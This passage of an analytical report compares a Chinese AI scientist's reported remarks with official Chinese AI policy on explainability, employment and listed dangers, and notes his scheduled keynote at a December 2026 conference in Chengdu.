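Dai's remarks on explainability are more useful, because he gave a technical reason why it is difficult. The initiative and the action plan ask developers to make AI explainable as though this were mainly a matter of effort. An official who took Dai's reason seriously would be slower to assume that a developer can meet the requirement. In the surviving reports, Dai does not say what developers should do in the meantime.

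Jobs are the one subject on which Dai and the official line differ. China Daily reported that he dismissed concerns about AI replacing human tasks. The chair's statement of July 2026 calls for systematic assessment of AI's effect on employment and for protection of workers' rights and dignity, and CAAI's own ethics chief had raised the problem of unemployment in 2019. Dai made his remark a year before the chair's statement, and AI progressed rapidly in between, so he may have changed his mind, though there is no report that he has.

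Dai's reported speeches omit many dangers that the government or the 16 societies name: deepfakes and disinformation, leaks of personal data, terrorist and criminal use, attacks on infrastructure, self-replication, escape and loss of control. This does not show that he thinks them unimportant, since his audiences had come to hear about computing hardware, brain science or industry. A committee drafting a policy statement has more reason to make its list complete.

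Dai was due to speak again at the China AI conference in Chengdu on 5 and 6 December 2026. 新闻晨报's *2026中国人工智能大会（CCAI2026）举办* (2026), an advance notice, lists him among the keynote speakers, who were to cover basic theory, key technologies, applications and the training of specialists. The safety of large models was scheduled for the separate specialist forums.
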